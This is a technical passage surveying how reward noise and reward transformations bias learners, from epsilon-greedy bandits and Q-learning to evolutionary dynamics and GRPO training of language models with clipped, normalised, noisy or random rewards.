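The other simulations relax the theorem's conditions, using 100 runs each and $\varepsilon_t=1/t$. The learner still settled on the safe action when its reward was 10 and the risky rewards followed a skewed distribution, an exponential with the same mean. It did the same when both actions had a mean of 0.5. When every good action was noisy, with rewards spread evenly over ±0.25, ±0.5 or ±1, the learner chose the least noisy one most often and the noisiest least often, but did not completely abandon any.

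The bias can also lower the learner's reward. In one simulation, the safe action always gave 0 and the risky action gave between −1 and 1.2, with a mean of 0.1. After 1,000 rounds, the learner still chose the safe action more than half the time. This is unsurprising given the exploration schedule. With three actions, one of them clearly bad, a learner with a low estimate of the risky action's value explores it only about 2.5 times on average in the first 1,000 rounds, and about another 2.3 times before round 1,000,000.

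Haupt and Narayanan give two hypothetical examples of what such a rule could do. It could make a shopping platform favour its own brand if the platform measures that brand's appeal more accurately. It could also make a lender turn away applicants whose credit records vary more, even if those applicants are just as likely to repay.

### The hot stove effect

Organization researchers described this mechanism much earlier. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) proposed that people and institutions often appear risk-averse and resistant to change because they learn by repeating actions that have succeeded, whereas the usual explanation is that they have cautious traits. Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect. Someone who burns a hand on a stove and then avoids all stoves never finds out that most of them are cold.

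Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when a poor estimate makes the learner sample an option less often instead of avoiding it completely. The paper also shows that most Bayesian learners, who update their beliefs by the rules of probability, underestimate the option's value. With a correct prior, their average error is still zero, because the remaining learners overestimate the value by a larger margin.

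Skewed rewards can temporarily reverse the effect. Suppose the risky action gives +1/3 nine times out of ten and −3 otherwise, for a mean of 0. After five tries, 59 per cent of learners have seen no loss and rate it above a safe action that always gives 0. But after their first loss, most of them will rate it below the safe action and seldom try it again. Even with skewed rewards, the chance that a random walk without a trend stays positive for $n$ steps shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, as long as the variance is finite, so learners eventually prefer the safe action.

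### Economists' reinforcement rules

Some learning rules in economics make an action more likely in proportion to its payoff, without keeping an estimate to correct. In *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations*, Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014) cite two well-known families of such rules, due to Börgers and Sarin and to Erev and Roth. Small differences in how these rules turn payoffs into probabilities change how they respond to risk, as two calculations show.

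In the first rule, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a payoff of $r$ moves the chosen action's probability a fraction $\kappa r$ of the remaining distance to 1. The expected change in the risky action's probability is exactly

$$\kappa p(1-p)(\mu_R-\mu_S).$$

There is no second-order drift because the probability changes in direct proportion to the payoff, with no nonlinear function in between. If the safe action pays 0.5 and the risky one pays 0 or 1 with equal chance, the average probability stays where it started. If the learner instead responded to the square root of the payoff, its average response would be 0.5 for the risky action and 0.71 for the safe one. With $\kappa=0.1$ and $p=0.5$, the risky action's probability would then fall by about 0.005 per round on average. Any response that flattens out at high payoffs has the same effect.

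The second rule, the basic form of Erev and Roth's model, gives each action a running total of its payoffs and picks actions in proportion to their totals. Let $Q$ be the sum of the totals. A payoff of $r$ raises the chosen action's share in proportion to $r/(Q+r)$, which flattens as $r$ grows because the payoff also enlarges the denominator. With equal mean payoffs, the average change in the risky action's probability is approximately

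$$-\frac{p(1-p)(\sigma_R^2-\sigma_S^2)}{Q^2}.$$

This drift is away from the noisier action at every value of $p$. For example, when both totals are 5, the safe action's reward is 1, and the risky action's reward is 0 or 2, the probability of choosing the risky action falls from 0.5 to about 0.498 on average. The drift shrinks as the totals grow, so most of it happens early.

### The boring areas trap

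Epsilon-greedy with simple averages eventually finds the better action, because its estimates become more accurate and it never completely stops exploring. Many reinforcement-learning programs have neither safeguard. Q-learning, for example, moves its estimate $Q(a)$ of an action's value a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward each new result:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)Q(a) + \alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(a')\right).$$

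The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. Because the step size $\alpha$ does not shrink, the estimated value of a noisy action keeps fluctuating however long training lasts.

Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning*, call the consequence the "boring areas trap". A run of bad rewards pushes the estimate of a good but noisy action below that of a worse but steady one, and the learner switches. It needs a run of bad rewards from the steady action, which they call a "complementary error", to switch back. Such a run is rare when the action's rewards vary little and impossible when they are constant. Vivanti (2021), in *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?*, describes reward noise as a kind of implicit exploration, since a noisy action gives the learner more occasions to leave it.

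In one run without exploration, the better action had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 7, and the worse one had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The learner switched to the worse action at episode 40 and did not return to the better one until episode 320. Vivanti and colleagues then trained 50 learners for 10,000 episodes at each of many combinations of noise, keeping the means at 1 and 0. All the learners chose the better action when the two noise levels were similar, even if both were high. Most chose the worse one when only the better action was very noisy. This is good evidence that the difference in noise matters, not just the total amount.

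Their most dramatic result is harder to explain. The better arm of a two-armed bandit had a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.5, while the other always gave 0. All 100 learners started with correct estimates and explored less over time, with $\alpha=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.95$, yet all ended up on the arm that gave nothing. Under the update rule as printed, they should not stay there. Each time a learner chooses the worthless arm while rating it highest, that arm's estimate shrinks by 0.25 per cent, so it should soon fall below the other arm's estimate.

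The trap is easier to see in a learner that counts only immediate rewards ($\gamma=0$). Its estimate of the better arm fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Eventually this estimate falls below 0, while the other arm's estimate stays at exactly 0. The learner can then return to the better arm only by exploring, and if exploration has faded, it keeps choosing the other arm. A smaller $\alpha$ makes such drops rarer but slows learning.

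Vivanti and colleagues based their remedy on an experiment in which adding a little noise improved people's choices. Their method estimates how noisy the rewards are in different situations and adds random noise to the steadier ones until all are about equally noisy. In the two-armed problem, it would add noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 to the constant arm. This leaves the means unchanged, but the learner can now misjudge either arm. With the added noise, most of the 100 learners ended on the better arm.

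They also tried the method on a program learning to drive in a simulator. The car drove for longer once the method began adding noise, but adding the same noise everywhere shortened its drives. They report no repeated runs of this test, so the evidence is weak.

### How an actor-critic can inherit the bias

An actor-critic method trains a policy, the actor, using a critic's estimates. Vivanti and colleagues believe that these methods also favour steady actions, because a critic predicts steady rewards more accurately and is trained to minimize prediction error. They did not test this on an actor-critic. Their argument also has a gap, because training the critic changes its predictions for actions the learner has already taken but does not, in the usual design, push the actor toward actions that are easier to predict.

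Uneven sampling gives a better reason to expect the bias. Take the safe-or-risky problem again, with a critic that already knows the safe action gives 0. Let $q$ be its estimate of the risky action's mean reward. The true mean is also 0, so $q$ is pure error. Each time the learner tries the risky action, the critic moves $q$ a fraction $\alpha$ toward the reward. The actor takes the average policy-gradient step that the critic's estimate implies, so in every round the logit gap moves by

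$$2\eta p(1-p)q.$$

On average the critic removes $\alpha pq$ of the error per round, so the gap moves by $2\eta(1-p)/\alpha$ for each unit of error removed. This movement is larger when the risky action is rare. The critic corrects an overestimate quickly because the overestimate makes the risky action more common, whereas an underestimate makes the action rarer and so continues to shift the policy for longer.

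With $\eta=\alpha=0.1$, a starting probability of 0.5 and no further noise, an initial error of +1 eventually moves the risky action's probability to about 0.69, and an initial error of −1 moves it to about 0.22. These probabilities average 0.45, although the errors were equal and opposite.

In a real run, fresh noise arrives with every try. The error and the gap then change together, but one combination of them has no trend, $z+e^z+2\eta q/\alpha$. For small steps, this implies that the average gap shifts by

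$$-2\eta^2\sigma_R^2p^2(1-p)^2$$

per round, whereas under ordinary REINFORCE it does not shift at all. The second-order drift is still present and pulls the other way when $p$ is low. Together they give an average change in probability of

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta p] \approx 2\eta^2\sigma_R^2p^2(1-p)^3(1-3p).$$

The noisy action now gains probability on average only when its probability is below one third, instead of one half. The difference grows much larger over a long run. With $\eta=0.1$, $\sigma_R=1$ and equal starting probabilities, the noisy action is ahead after a million rounds in only about one run in twenty, compared with about two thirds of runs under REINFORCE with an exact baseline. These figures come from the small-step calculation, not from published experiments.

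The bias would disappear in this example if the critic learned about the risky action at a constant rate, such as from a separate policy that tried both actions equally often. The bias also depends on the actor using a separate value estimate for each action. Many actor-critic methods use the critic mainly as a baseline, which is the same for every action. In a bandit, such a method is REINFORCE with a learned baseline. In longer tasks, the critic's estimates of later situations may replace part of the observed reward, and errors about rarely visited situations can then affect the actor's updates.

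### Noise that compounds in a population

Evolutionary game theory offers a way to study noise without uneven sampling. Its models follow a large population in which each member uses one strategy, and the share of members using a strategy corresponds to the probability that a learner chooses an action. In the replicator equation, the standard model without noise, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Biological growth, imitation and learning all lead to this equation when payoffs have no noise, but they lead to three different equations when payoffs are noisy.

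Noise matters here only if it affects everyone who uses a strategy at once, because shocks that hit individuals independently average out in a large population. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2014), in *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks*, give the example of squirrels that store many nuts or few. Storing many helps in a long winter but exposes a squirrel to predators, so the harshness of the winter affects which group as a whole does better.

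Fudenberg and Harris introduced a model of these aggregate shocks in 1992. The number of individuals that use a strategy grows at an average rate $C$, with random shocks of size $\sigma$. After time $t$ the number is

$$Z(t) = Z(0)\exp\left[\left(C-\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\right)t+\sigma W(t)\right],$$

where $W$ is Brownian motion. The random term grows only like $\sqrt{t}$, so the typical growth rate is the mean minus half the variance. If two strategies have the same mean, the share of the noisier one falls to zero with probability one.

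To see where the loss comes from, suppose a group is equally likely to grow by half in a good year or shrink by half in a bad one. A good year and a bad year together multiply its size by $1.5\times0.5=0.75$, so after 50 of each it has fallen to less than a millionth of its original size. Its expected size stays constant only because the group becomes enormous in a tiny fraction of possible histories. The group's share cannot exceed one, so those histories cannot make up for the rest when the share is averaged.

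Here, the noisier strategy survives only if its mean growth rate is higher by at least half the difference in variances. With standard deviations of 0.5 and 0, the required advantage is 0.125. This advantage is a true risk premium that does not depend on a learning rate or shrink over time.

### Noise in imitation

Mertikopoulos and Viossat study a population whose members copy each other's strategies, with a probability that depends on the current noisy payoffs. The shocks now act directly on the shares. For two strategies with equal means, the risky strategy's share $X$ follows

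$$dX = X(1-X)\left(\sigma_R\,dW_R-\sigma_S\,dW_S\right).$$

This equation has no trend term, so the expected share stays at its starting value whatever the noise levels. In each individual population, however, one strategy eventually takes over, and the chance that it is the risky one equals the risky strategy's initial share.

The takeover happens because a small share that rises and then falls by the same percentage ends up lower than it started. For example, a share of 0.01 that rises by 10 per cent and then falls by 10 per cent ends at 0.0099. The same happens to the other strategy's share when that is small, so noise pushes the population toward whichever strategy is already more common. If two of three strategies are noiseless and all start with equal shares, the noisy one takes over with probability 1/3. Otherwise it disappears, and the other two end up with half the population each.

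Strong noise can therefore preserve a worse strategy. Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that the worse of two strategies is certain to die out if its mean payoff is lower by more than half the sum of the two payoff variances. If both standard deviations are 1, this means a difference of more than 1. If the difference is smaller, the worse strategy has a positive chance of taking over. If people instead copy strategies according to their accumulated payoffs, the noise averages out and worse strategies die out at any noise level.

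### Noise in accumulated scores

In the third model, exponential learning, each player adds up the payoffs of each strategy, including those they did not use, into a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2010), in *The Emergence of Rational Behavior in the Presence of Stochastic Perturbations*, add random errors to the scores and show that strictly worse strategies still die out, however large the errors. This happens because a difference in mean payoffs adds up in proportion to time, while the accumulated errors grow only in proportion to the square root of time.

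When means are equal, only the errors matter. Suppose three strategies have the same mean and only the first is noisy. After the common part of the scores cancels, the first strategy's probability is

$$X_1(t) = \frac{e^{\sigma W(t)}}{e^{\sigma W(t)}+2}.$$

Its score error $\sigma W(t)$ has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{t}$. As time passes, this error becomes either very large or very negative, with equal chances. If it is very large, $X_1$ is close to 1, and if it is very negative, $X_1$ is close to 0. The expected probability therefore tends to

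$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times1+\tfrac{1}{2}\times0=\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The two quiet strategies split the other half equally, so each has an expected probability of 1/4. The noisy strategy's expected probability starts at 1/3 and rises to about 0.36 when $\sigma\sqrt{t}=1$, 0.42 when it is 3, and 0.47 when it is 10.

This limit doesn't depend on the number of quiet strategies. The noisy strategy still approaches one half against nine quiet ones, because they all have the same score and it only needs to beat that score. If two of three strategies are equally noisy, the quiet one leads only when both of the others have negative errors, which happens a quarter of the time, so each noisy strategy has an expected probability of 3/8. When all strategies are equally noisy, each gets an equal share. Noise helps in this model because the highest score wins, and a variable score is more often the highest.

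The early part of this rise is the second-order drift of a softmax learner. Starting from equal probabilities over $k$ actions, Mertikopoulos and Moustakas' equation gives the REINFORCE formula's drift multiplied by $k$. A REINFORCE learner receives noise about an action only when it chooses that action, about once in $k$ rounds, while these players receive noise about every action all the time.

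### Which step sets the direction

These rules can be compared by the long-run expected share of one noisy action whose mean equals that of the others, starting from equal shares:

| Rule | Two actions | Three actions |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy with fading exploration | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but seeing every action's reward | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Exponential learning | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Population growth with aggregate shocks | 0 | 0 |
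| Imitation of current payoffs | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The first two rows differ only in which rewards the learner samples. If epsilon-greedy sees the risky reward in every round, it corrects low estimates as quickly as high ones. The noisy action's average is then above the others half the time, so the learner picks that action half the time, just as in exponential learning. Epsilon-greedy therefore avoids noisy actions only because of uneven sampling.

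Exponential learning adds noise to each strategy's score, so a gain and an equal loss cancel. In a growing population with aggregate shocks, noise multiplies the number of individuals using each strategy, so a gain and an equal percentage loss leave fewer than before. Subtracting $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2t$ from each score turns the exponential learning model into the aggregate-shocks model and lowers the noisy strategy's share from one half to zero. Imitation applies noise directly to the shares, so their averages stay the same.

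The rule that turns scores into choice probabilities also matters, especially early on. Bravo and Mertikopoulos consider a rule that replaces softmax with the set of probabilities closest to the scores. For three strategies with one noisy score $u$ and the others at 0, this gives the noisy strategy a probability of $\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{2}{3}u$ as long as $u$ is between −1/2 and 1. Within that range the probability is linear in $u$, so equal errors up and down cancel and noise causes no drift. Outside it, the probability stays at 0 or 1. Because the starting probability of 1/3 is closer to 0 than to 1, large errors raise the average, and the noisy strategy's average probability again approaches one half.

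## Clipping and normalising rewards

In ordinary REINFORCE the reward enters each update only as a multiplier, so its variance cannot affect the average step. Many training programs transform the reward first, by capping extreme values or dividing by a standard deviation, to stop a few large rewards from dominating the update. If the program replaces each reward $r$ with $f(r)$, the average change in the logit gap becomes

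$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = 2\eta p(1-p)\left(\mathbb{E}[f(r_R)]-\mathbb{E}[f(r_S)]\right).$$

When $f$ is not a straight line, the action with the higher mean reward can have the lower mean transformed reward. The learner then moves, on average, toward the worse action. This effect is proportional to the learning rate, so at small rates it usually outweighs the second-order drift.

### Clipping

Suppose the risky action gives a reward of +10 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise, for a mean of 1.2, and the safe action always gives 0. Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 turns the +10 into +1 and leaves the −1 unchanged. The risky action's mean is now $0.2-0.8=-0.6$, so the learner moves toward the safe action.

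The learner would become indifferent only if the safe reward fell to −0.6, so the risk premium is 1.8 at any learning rate. Without clipping, the second-order drift could offset a difference in means of at most $\eta$ times the variance, which is about 0.19 at $\eta=0.01$ and shrinks as $\eta$ does.

Clipping does not always penalise noise. A cap discards part of the gains and a floor discards part of the losses, so the direction depends on where the rewards lie:

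| Safe reward | Risky rewards, equally likely | Clipped safe mean | Clipped risky mean | Learner moves toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Safe |
| 0 | −2 or 2 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| −1 | −2 or 0 | −1 | −0.5 | Risky |

If a smooth function $f$ transforms the reward $r$, the mean of $f(r)$ is approximately $f(\mu)+\tfrac{1}{2}f''(\mu)\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of $r$. The transformation therefore makes the learner risk-averse if $f$ flattens as rewards rise ($f''<0$) and risk-seeking if $f$ steepens ($f''>0$).

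Some programs clip the advantage instead of the reward, so the baseline no longer cancels out of the expected gradient. In the +10 or −1 problem, if the baseline is the policy's mean reward, $1.2p$, the clipped advantage of the risky action still averages −0.6, while the safe action's is $-1.2p$, with a floor of −1. So the learner moves toward the safe action when $p$ is below one half and toward the risky action when $p$ is above one half. The starting policy therefore determines which action it learns to choose, even though the risky action has the higher mean reward whatever the value of $p$.

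### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a common method for training language models. The model writes $n$ answers to one prompt, a program scores them, and answer $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n(r_j-\bar r)^2},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. Subtracting the mean cancels noise shared by the whole group and keeps the average step's direction. The divisor $s$ causes the trouble, because each answer's own reward helps to determine it. A large reward raises the divisor and so shrinks its own advantage.

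In a group of two answers with different rewards, normalising always gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1. Only the sign of the reward difference then affects the update, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Suppose a risky answer earns +3 with probability 0.4 and −1 otherwise, for a mean of 0.6, and a safe one always earns 0. When a group contains one of each, the risky answer gets +1 in 40 per cent of cases and −1 in 60 per cent, an average of −0.2. When both answers are of the same kind, their updates cancel because they push the same logits in opposite directions. The learner therefore moves toward the safe answer, even though its mean reward is lower.

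It would do so even if the safe answer's reward were −0.9, because the risky answer would still lose more often than it won. The learner now responds to how often each kind of answer wins. If the risky answer's reward were +1 with probability 0.6 and −3 otherwise, its mean reward would be −0.6, yet the learner would move toward it.

Larger groups keep more information about the size of rewards, but the advantages are still bounded. They sum to zero within a group and their squares sum to $n$, so none can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$ in size. With eight answers the limit is $\sqrt7$, or about 2.65. An answer's advantage reaches this limit whenever it beats seven answers with equal rewards, whether by 0.01 or by 10,000.

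This limit matters most when risky answers are rare. A group of eight then seldom contains more than one, and a lone risky answer has an advantage of $+\sqrt7$ or $-\sqrt7$ regardless of the size of its gain or loss. The table gives the average change in the logit gap for the answer that earns +3 or −1, in units of the learning rate. The averages are computed by summing over all possible groups, with each update averaged over the answers in the group.

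| Answers per group | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.036 | −0.100 | −0.036 |
| 8 | −0.049 | +0.077 | +0.039 |
| Very many | +0.167 | +0.212 | +0.058 |

With groups of eight answers, the learner moves away from the better but riskier answer if its starting probability is below about 0.28, and toward it otherwise. With very large groups, one reward hardly affects the divisor, so the average step points toward the answer with the higher mean reward. Without the division, it does so at every group size.

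None of this happens if the rewards for each kind of answer are distributed symmetrically about the same mean $\mu$. Reflecting every reward in a group about $\mu$, so that $r$ becomes $2\mu-r$, keeps the group's standard deviation the same and changes the sign of every advantage. The reflected group is exactly as likely as the original, so each kind's average advantage is zero, even if one kind is far noisier than the other. The same is true of reward clipping if the clipping range is centred on $\mu$, as in the middle row of the earlier table.

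The second-order drift remains, but division changes its size. With two answers per group, a safe reward of 0 and risky rewards of $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$, each mixed pair moves the gap by $\eta$ in one direction or the other, whatever the value of $\sigma$. The average change in the risky answer's probability is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta p]\approx\eta^2p^2(1-p)^2(1-2p).$$

The drift no longer depends on the variance, so noise of 0.01 moves the policy as much as noise of 100. The drifts at $p=0.1$ and $p=0.9$ are also equal and opposite, whereas under ordinary REINFORCE their ratio is nine to one.

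### Right-or-wrong rewards

Many language models train on mathematics or programming problems where a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviation cannot reverse the learner's preferences here, even if the checker is noisy.

The reason is that, when the rewards of the other answers in the group are fixed, an answer's advantage is $b$ if its reward is 1 and a lower value, $a$, if its reward is 0. A kind of answer that succeeds with probability $q$ therefore has mean reward $q$ and average advantage $a+(b-a)q$. Since $b > a$, a kind of answer with a higher mean reward always has a higher average advantage. The reversal in the previous example required three different rewards: 3, 0 and −1.

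Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, use a similar calculation to find that, with such rewards and large groups, GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{P}$, where $P$ is the probability of a correct answer to the prompt. This function increases with $P$, so for a single prompt, maximising it is equivalent to maximising $P$. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer it to $P$ when there are many prompts, and find its practical effect hard to predict.

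With many questions, division changes how much each one contributes. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact update for a finite group. If $k$ of $n$ answers are correct, the GRPO update equals

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(n-k)}}{n}$$

times the difference between the average gradient direction of the correct answers and that of the wrong ones. The multiplier is the group's standard deviation. Without the division, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO, it would be the square of that number. An evenly split group of eight has a multiplier of 0.5 under GRPO, and a group with one correct answer has 0.33. Under Dr. GRPO they have 0.25 and 0.11, so the lopsided group counts for less relative to the split one.

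Bay and Yearick apply their formulas to the measured difficulty of 215,608 mathematics problems in the Big-Math dataset. Very easy and very hard problems contribute 13.9 per cent of the large-group gradient without division and 24.7 per cent with it. With eight answers per problem, 44 per cent of groups contain only correct or only wrong answers and so produce no update. A third method, DAPO, discards those groups and samples others.

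These differences are between prompts, so they do not make a model prefer answers with noisy or steady rewards for any one prompt. When prompts share parameters, though, changing each prompt's weight can still change what the model learns.

### When an answer's reward depends on the others

The group mean is a harmless baseline only if choosing one answer does not change the rewards of the others. Some training programs break this condition by adding a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. If a group has two different answers, both get the same bonus, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The learner then gets the same signal from two different, equally good answers as from two copies of one.

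Gao and colleagues prove that for larger groups, subtracting the mean leaves such a bonus with less than half of its proper weight. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model to match the spread of human answers to opinion questions. With two samples per question, GRPO without the standard-deviation division raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, because the model converged on the majority answer. A corrected baseline lowered the error to 0.08. This loss of variety did not require reward noise, so convergence on one answer is not by itself evidence of risk aversion.

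### Noisy scores

To get helpful or well-written answers, people usually train a second model, called a reward model, to score each answer on a continuous scale. These scores are noisy and take many values, so normalising them by division can reverse the preference between two kinds of answer and can give too much weight to prompts where the scores differ mainly by chance.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse the second problem in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They treat each score as the answer's true quality plus noise of variance $\tau^2$, drawn independently for each answer. The group's variance is then approximately the variance of true quality plus $\tau^2$. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 on two prompts, while true quality has a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 0.1 on the second. Dividing by the group's standard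 deviation leaves noise of about 0.29 in the first prompt's advantages and 0.95 in the second's, so the second prompt contributes more than three times as much noise even though there is little to learn from it.

An experiment tested the division by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with eight answers per prompt scored by a reward model. Removing the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model compares answers, from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent. On creative-writing prompts from a harder test, the win rate rose from 61.1 to 68.1 per cent, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped slightly. The model also gave slightly more varied answers without the division. The division made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics.

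This is reasonable evidence that division can do harm when scores are continuous. It is weaker evidence that noise is the cause, because the experiment neither measured nor varied the noise. The experiment also could not reveal a preference for steady answers, because the analysis assumes that all answers are equally noisy.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, train language models on tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and study prompts where all the answers get similar rewards. Their updates combine a reward term with regularisation terms that keep the model close to its starting point and its answers varied. They sort prompts by reward variance and find that the reward term's gradient grows with that variance while the regularisation gradient stays the same size, so regularisation dominates on low-variance prompts. They argue that this leads to "template collapse",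 in which a model's written reasoning still varies between attempts but hardly depends on the problem.

The paper's main text and one of its figure captions disagree about the lowest-variance prompts. According to the main text, the reward part of the gradient nearly vanishes on these prompts, but according to the caption it remains substantial and carries almost no useful signal. If advantages are not divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the reward part should vanish along with the variance. If they are, the caption's account should hold, because the squared advantages average 1 in every group whose rewards differ at all. For example, if seven answers score 0.50 and one scores 0.51 by chance, that one gets an advantage of $\sqrt7$, the maximum possible in a group of eight.

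In its strongest test, *RAGEN-2* ranks prompts by reward variance at each step and trains four separate models, each on a different quarter. Their success rates on Sokoban, from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, were 21.1, 19.5, 10.7 and 11.0 per cent. Sokoban has no randomness, so the variance comes from differences between the model's attempts. The result shows that models learn more from prompts with varied outcomes, but it doesn't show whether training on low-variance prompts works less well because they carry too little signal or because their noise is amplified.

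Wang and colleagues keep only the prompts with the highest reward variance. With PPO, the older method on which GRPO builds, this raised the best success rate, averaged over four tasks, from 67.6 to 74.5 per cent. With GRPO, the average rose by 3.7 points, although one task fell by 3.0 points. The benefit depended on the variance reflecting real differences rather than randomness in the task. On FrozenLake, a navigation task where the floor can be slippery, filtering helped when up to half of the moves were random, but the advantage disappeared at 80 per cent or more.

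The variance in these experiments differs by prompt, but a filter can also affect preferences between answers, because it selects groups using the same rewards the learner trains on. In the earlier example, the risky answer gets +3 or −1 and the safe answer gets 0. With groups of two, a mixed pair has a variance of 2.25 when the risky answer gets +3 and 0.25 when it gets −1. A rule that kept only groups with a variance above 1 would keep every mixed pair with a +3 and discard every one with a −1. The learner would then move toward the risky answer, as it would under training that rewards only the best of several attempts. If the risky answer got +1 or −3 instead, the same rule would keep only the mixed pairs with a −3.

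### Unreliable checkers

Automatic checkers also make mistakes in right-or-wrong tasks. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) models these mistakes with two error rates, the probability $\rho^+$ that a wrong answer passes and the probability $\rho^-$ that a correct answer fails. The checker draws errors separately for each answer, and the variance of this noise depends on whether the answer is correct. With $\rho^+=0.1$ and $\rho^-=0.2$, the reward variance is 0.09 for wrong answers and 0.16 for correct ones.

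Correct answers have noisier rewards in this example, but the learner does not avoid them. Their mean reward is 0.8, compared with 0.1 for wrong answers. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that without the division, errors multiply the average gradient by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, here 0.7, and leave its direction unchanged. With the division, the factor is different but the direction is still right, which agrees with the straight-line argument above. Training still settles at a lower accuracy when the gradient is smaller, because the regularisation term that pulls the model back toward its starting point does not shrink with it.

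Their correction estimates the two error rates from examples with known answers and replaces each observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

The mean of $\hat r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first with artificial errors and then with real reward models. These results are without the division:

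| Model and source of errors | Accuracy without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, $\rho^+=0.1$, $\rho^-=0.2$ | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, $\rho^+=0.4$, $\rho^-=0.5$ | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, $\rho^+=0.1$, $\rho^-=0.2$ | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AceMath reward model | 52.5% | 59.2% |

Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3 per cent with perfect rewards. Every prompt in the experiments has the same two error rates, so once the learner subtracts the group mean, the correction only multiplies all the advantages by a constant, about 1.7 for AceMath. This increases the reward's weight relative to the regularisation term, as weakening that term would, but removes no noise from individual verdicts. The extra weight may explain why Llama-3.2-1B scored higher with corrected rewards (71.0 per cent) than with perfect ones (65.7 per cent).

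Because of the division, multiplying the rewards doesn't change the advantages, so El Mansouri and colleagues also adjust the divisor. They also include comparison runs that correct only the reward, which by their own argument should have exactly the same advantages as uncorrected runs. Yet accuracy with one reward model was 72.8 per cent, compared with 76.5 for uncorrected runs, and with the other it was 73.1, compared with 72.4. They interpret the drop as evidence that both corrections are necessary. It more likely reflects chance differences between runs or details of the code, in which case the full correction's gains of about 3 points over uncorrected GRPO are weak evidence that it helps.

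Neither the theorem nor the correction covers a checker whose error rates depend on a solution's style. *Noise-corrected GRPO* mentions language-model judges that accept wrong solutions because they contain phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step." Correcting for the average error rates does not remove this bias in favour of the phrase.

### Adding noise on purpose

In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) add noise to rewards that had none. They draw a random number with mean zero for each answer and add it to the checker's score before the group normalisation. The draws are independent and come from the same distribution for every answer and prompt.

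They report that models trained this way matched ordinary GRPO after about 10 per cent of the training steps, and did 4 per cent better after similar training time. They attribute this to smoother gradients. With right-or-wrong rewards, the gradient can jump when one answer changes from wrong to right. It disappears when all the answers in a group get the same score, but added noise gives even those groups a gradient.

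In a group where all the answers are correct, however, that gradient is entirely noise, and dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 produces advantages as large as those in a group where half the answers are wrong, and halving the noise would not make them smaller. All the answers in such a group have the same mean and the same noise, so each one's average advantage is zero. The noise makes the model's preferences change at random without favouring any answer on average.

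Wei and colleagues also cite theorems showing that low reward variance slows learning. But variance in those theorems means the spread of mean rewards, which random noise doesn't increase, so the theorems don't explain the result. Wandering could still help by moving a model away from a concentrated policy, as noise did for the alternate policy-gradient update described earlier.

The result is hard to reconcile with the view that amplified noise on uninformative prompts does harm. Training may tolerate a little extra noise when scores are accurate, as on mathematics problems, but not when the reward model is already noisy. Changing the amount of noise only in groups where every answer is correct or every answer is wrong would test this directly.

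### Random rewards

Training on random rewards can improve a model's accuracy, even though the rewards carry no information about its answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on such rewards, and its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The Llama and OLMo models they tried mostly did not benefit. The noise had the same distribution for every answer and every prompt, so differences in variance between actions cannot explain its effect.

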